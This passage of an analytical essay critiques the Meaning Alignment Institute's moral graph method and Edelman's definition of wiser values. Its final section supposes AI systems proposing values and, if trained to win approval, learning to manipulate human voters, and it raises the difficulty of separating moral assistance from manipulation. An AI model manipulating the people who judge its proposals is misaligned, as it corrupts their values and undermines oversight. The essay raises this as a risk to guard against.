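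No one seems to have built a larger moral graph from human judgements since the 500-person trial. None of the posts listed on the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter page, which run to February 2026, announces one or reports a second trial, and no independent group appears to have repeated the first. The institute drafted a proposal to use a moral graph in San Francisco's housing policy debates, but lists that work as unfunded. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still used the 500-person trial as their main example of Moral Graph Elicitation. They conceded that thick models of value had few implementations, and said it was an open question whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations.

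## Is the test too subjective?

Edelman's test depends on people's judgments, which can be wrong. The person who changes decides whether they still need the old value, and in the trial, strangers judged whether a similar change would make someone wiser.

### Would a convert pass the test?

Someone who joins a controlling religious group may sincerely report that they no longer need to think for themselves, and an employee whose manager has worn them down for years may just as sincerely report that they no longer need to speak up. Economists and philosophers call a version of this problem adaptive preferences, in which people with few options come to want only what they can get. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), citing the economist Amartya Sen, gives this as one reason preferences are an unreliable guide to well-being. Zhang and Lu (2026) argue that historical and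 structural inequalities shape people's preferences before any AI system records them.

None of these writers is criticising Edelman, and the Meaning Alignment Institute names Sen's work as one source of its method. But values could adapt as preferences do. A woman whose family has never let her work may value devotion to the household, and say that it covers everything she once wanted from independence.

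The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), again without Edelman in mind. She imagines that your friends have all become vampires and tell you it's wonderful. They know what it's like and you can't, but they are judging by tastes they acquired when they became vampires. Paul mainly asks how anyone could rationally choose such a change in advance, and her real cases include having a child. Her example also shows why a convert's approval of their own conversion is weak evidence that it made them wiser.

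Asking strangers helps only partly, because although they haven't acquired the convert's tastes, they may not know what the new life is like. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their participants could evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through the change. That is plausible when the change concerns homework, but less so when it concerns parenthood or faith.

Edelman could get some help from Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018). Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet say what is so good about it, but she knows her grasp is incomplete and is working to improve it. Callard thinks the student has a real reason to continue, though she will understand it fully only later. If Edelman required this kind of effort, the worn-down employee would fail the test, because they never set out to become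 someone who keeps quiet. But a recruit who studies every evening in the hope of seeing what the other members see would still pass.

Edelman's best reply is that the new value has to correct an error or omission in the old one, so feeling finished with the old value isn't enough. His published definitions don't quite require this. The "e.g." in the 2024 definition allows other reasons, and the 2025 restatement by Edelman and colleagues gives the error or omission only as an example. Edelman should probably make it a requirement.

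Even then, much would depend on what it means for a new value to have "clarified" the old one. If it only has to seem that way to the person, the recruit still passes, because a skilled recruiter will have explained that they were wrong to think they wanted independence, when they were only afraid of being let down. If the new value must really have clarified the old one, the recruit may fail, but then somebody else has to decide whether it did, and the definition doesn't say how.

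Values cards give an outsider something to check. Suppose a man values candour with his friends, and attends to moments when a friend might see something he has missed. In a controlling relationship he comes to value loyalty to his partner, and says that loyalty does everything candour did. If nothing on the loyalty card would lead him to notice what his friends can see, he has dropped that policy without replacing it, and his claim looks doubtful. So the reply works fairly well when people's values have been slowly worn down, since they often can't say what became of their old concerns, but it works poorly when they have learned a doctrine that includes an answer for each one.

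### Wiser by whose standard?

Taylor thinks that some things are worth caring about whether or not anyone wants them. A common objection to this kind of moral realism is that nothing in the world could make it true, so "wiser" would mean only "wiser to us". Taylor answers with his best account principle. If people can't make sense of their lives without terms such as courage and dignity, they have good reason to believe in what those terms describe until someone offers a better account. He adds that nobody needs a neutral standpoint to compare two views, as the cases of Galileo and Pete were meant to show.

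Burleigh (2025), in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit*, argues that Taylor moves beyond the usual opposition between moral realism and anti-realism. But Burleigh also finds that Taylor wanted a dialogue with the naturalists who try to explain values away, and failed to get them to respond. This is a practical weakness in Taylor's answer, since comparing two views can settle a disagreement only if the losing side recognises its mistake.

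Renahan objects instead that Taylor's picture of people moving towards ever clearer visions of the good is too concerned with the self. Renahan draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who put responsibility to other people at the centre of ethics, and wants to turn Taylor's best account into an expression of accountability. The same criticism applies to Edelman's definition, which considers only whether the person who changes still needs the old value. A daughter may come to value protecting her own energy instead of being patient with her elderly father. He may still need her patience even though she no longer does. She could look for a value that balances her needs with his, but the definition doesn't require her to.

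The most direct criticism of moral graphs comes from *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a discussion on the Second Renaissance forum. One commenter suspects that a moral graph only records the values a population already has, even though people may have the wrong values and be unable to recognise it. Another says that aggregation won't help if people are bad at perceiving what is good. Someone replies by asking how anyone would know that people had the wrong values, since the critics are people too.

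That reply is fair, and close to Taylor's. Anyone who thinks a whole society is mistaken still has to point to something it has overlooked, which is the kind of comparison Edelman recommends. But a moral graph can contain only the values that somebody submits, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the moral progress humans have made so far limits what their method can find. If the citizens of ancient Athens had made a moral graph about the treatment of slaves, they might have agreed that mildness was wiser than harshness, but few of their cards, if any, would have raised the question of freeing the slaves.

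The Meaning Alignment Institute also applies some moral standards before anyone votes. In its 2023 proposal, the institute says "white supremacy" is not a value by its definition, and the interviewer should look for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community. Yet a sincere white supremacist could consider attention to race part of living well, which is all the institute's later definition requires. Most people would be glad to keep such views out of a moral graph, but the designers exclude them by their own moral judgement rather than by the definition.

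A majority vote does protect against individual errors. If 15 people each have a 60% chance of judging a change correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 21%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this kind of result in 1785. The result assumes that there is a correct answer, so a vote can't supply the missing standard. When most people share a prejudice, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

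A reader of the 2023 proposal doubted that mass public processes lead to wisdom, and preferred to rely on wise elders. The institute had partly anticipated this objection. It hoped that minority values would often do well, because a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner could write a card that other people would recognise as wiser than what they would have done. Giving such values a chance to win is an advantage over counting how many people already hold each value, although most voters still have to recognise the doctor's insight.

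One result from the trial shows how hard it is to separate wisdom from local culture. "Faith-anchored personal growth" was the winning value in the part of the graph that contained the "Religious Adherence" card. It is about the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this result as a move away from ideology, but a believer who thinks scripture or the church should correct a person's conscience could see it as a loss. American participants may also be unusually likely to favour the personal version.

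Klingefjord and colleagues say that they tested the method only on Americans because of cost, and that they don't yet know how well it works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects much of the apparent disagreement between cultures to shrink once researchers ask people why they put faith or science first. That may be true, but the trial didn't test it. Taylor's reply is good enough for people who can come to see a mistake they share, but it gives no reason to think that a majority of Americans would pick the same values as a majority elsewhere.

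### Did participants judge the values or the stories?

The definition is about someone who has really changed, but participants judged fictional people in stories GPT-4 wrote to make each change sound like a gain. A "yes" could therefore mean that the new value was wiser or that the story was convincing.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this makes the method susceptible to model bias, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants. They also defend the stories as a kind of deliberation, because participants see the moral reasoning for a link before they vote on it. The defense has some merit, since few people could compare two lists of attentional policies without help. But in most deliberation somebody argues the other side, and here participants read only the case for the change.

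One check is to tell the same story in reverse. Researchers could randomly assign one group to read about a person who moves from discipline to curiosity, and another to read about one who moves from curiosity to discipline, using the same prompts for both stories. Suppose 80% of the first group say the person became wiser. If only 20% of the second group say this, participants are responding to the values. If 80% of the second group also say it, they are responding to the storytelling, and the majority rule would give two arrows pointing in opposite directions. A figure in between, such as 50%, would suggest that both had an influence.

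Neither the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper describes a comparison like this. The Meaning Alignment Institute mentions eliminating two "bidirectional" edges, but it doesn't say whether participants had read stories in both directions or had disagreed about one. The small number of disputed edges doesn't settle this, because persuasive, one-sided stories would also produce few disputes. A generally enthusiastic commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the team's announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the team had data on how sensible changes to the process affect the results. Reversing the stories would be one such change.

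GPT-4 also had some influence over the cards. Before the trial, the institute had warned that a chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people values that weren't theirs. When the participant in the published interview rejected the "Religious Adherence" card, GPT-4 asked again in narrower terms, and the participant gave a qualified yes.

Edelman could reply that these faults lie in the trial, not the test. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real transitions that participants describe in their interviews, which would bring the measure much closer to the definition. It would also bring back the problem of the satisfied convert, whose true story may be very moving. The reply is enough to defend the definition, but the trial's 100 links remain weak evidence about which values are wiser.

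### Conflicts with no wiser value

Some conflicts may have no wiser value to find. Chang, whose work Edelman relies on for balancing values, argues elsewhere that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Someone might find that neither law nor philosophy would be the better career for them. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. Two values might also be on a par, and then even a good balancing value wouldn't show that one should give way to the other.

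Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that every conflict has a solution. They left conflicts they couldn't resolve out of the graph, which they say happened about 4% of the time, and a model using the graph would have to rely on its own discretion there. They also accept that some questions are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and that their process can't settle these. For these questions, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

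They expect these questions to appear as cycles in the graph. According to the 2023 proposal, each side in a power struggle would claim its own value was more comprehensive, so the arrows would point both ways. The institute would then remove the links and erase the related votes.

Cycles are a poor way to detect a power struggle, however, because ordinary disagreement can produce them too. Suppose three people rank three values for advising a friend:

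| | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Honesty | Tact | Loyalty |
| Ben | Tact | Loyalty | Honesty |
| Cleo | Loyalty | Honesty | Tact |

Ana and Cleo put honesty above tact, Ana and Ben put tact above loyalty, and Ben and Cleo put loyalty above honesty. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though all three people are sincere and none wants power over the others.

A power struggle may also produce no cycle. If 70% of participants belong to one group and all call its value wiser, the majority rule in the 2024 paper gives a single arrow in their favour. The stricter rule in the 2023 report, which let a substantial minority block an arrow, would probably have prevented this. The institute had said the process should resist being used by "the numerous against minorities", which was a good reason to keep the stricter rule.

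Another difficulty is that ranking values along a chain assumes "wiser than" is transitive, meaning that if A is wiser than B, and B is wiser than C, then A is wiser than C. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote and say that it seems to hold for at least one "step". Their evidence is the follow-up survey about whether each participant's value was in a fair position, but no participant had to compare the values on either side of theirs with each other.

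The definition gives some reason for doubt. An editor might start by valuing thoroughness and mark every error in a colleague's draft. She then moves to useful criticism, and marks the errors that the colleague would want to fix. Later she decides that what really mattered about useful criticism was helping the colleague develop, and she moves to encouraging growth. Each step looks like a gain in wisdom. But each new value kept only what seemed important in the one before it. She still marked most of the errors when she valued useful criticism, but she may not when she values encouraging growth, so she could find that she needs thoroughness again.

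Klingefjord and colleagues are right to leave a gap openly when they can't resolve a conflict. But they can't reliably identify where the gaps should be with their method. Without direct comparisons between the values at the two ends of a chain, a value's position several links up is less trustworthy than a single link.

### Values proposed by AI

These problems would become more serious if AI systems began adding to the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could propose new values and links for people to check. In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute set three conditions for this. The reasoning must be hard to counterfeit, so that an AI can't make a plausible case for arbitrary changes. People must be able to check the reasoning. And a series of sound, checkable steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The 2024 paper repeats the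 hope without the conditions.

The trial gives little reassurance about counterfeiting. The story in which discipline gives way to curiosity seems about as easy to write in reverse, and a much stronger model could presumably do better with less promising pairs of values. People can read such a story and form an opinion of it, but their approval doesn't check the story if they would also approve the opposite one.

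Avoiding a bizarre result is hard even if people check each step well. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being sound, all the steps in a chain of 20 will be sound only about 36% of the time. Even a chain of sound steps can lose something important, as the editor's did.

The commenter on LessWrong also warned that if AI systems propose changes to the graph, developers shouldn't let this become an optimisation loop unless they are really sure about it. Such a loop could start innocently, with people approving a value that an AI system proposed and developers training the next system on the new graph. That system then proposes more values while also advising the people who will vote on them. If training rewards it for winning approval, it may learn to manipulate the voters.

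Edelman and colleagues see this danger in methods that record values as plain text. After a long conversation with an AI system, they point out, it is hard to separate what users would have said on their own from suggestions they accepted. The same could be said of a values card that GPT-4 wrote and a participant approved. They leave open how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation, but they suggest that AI assistants should represent a user's values in a form the user can inspect and contest. This would expose some crude manipulation, but it would help less if the user's values had already shifted, because the user could then find nothing to object to.
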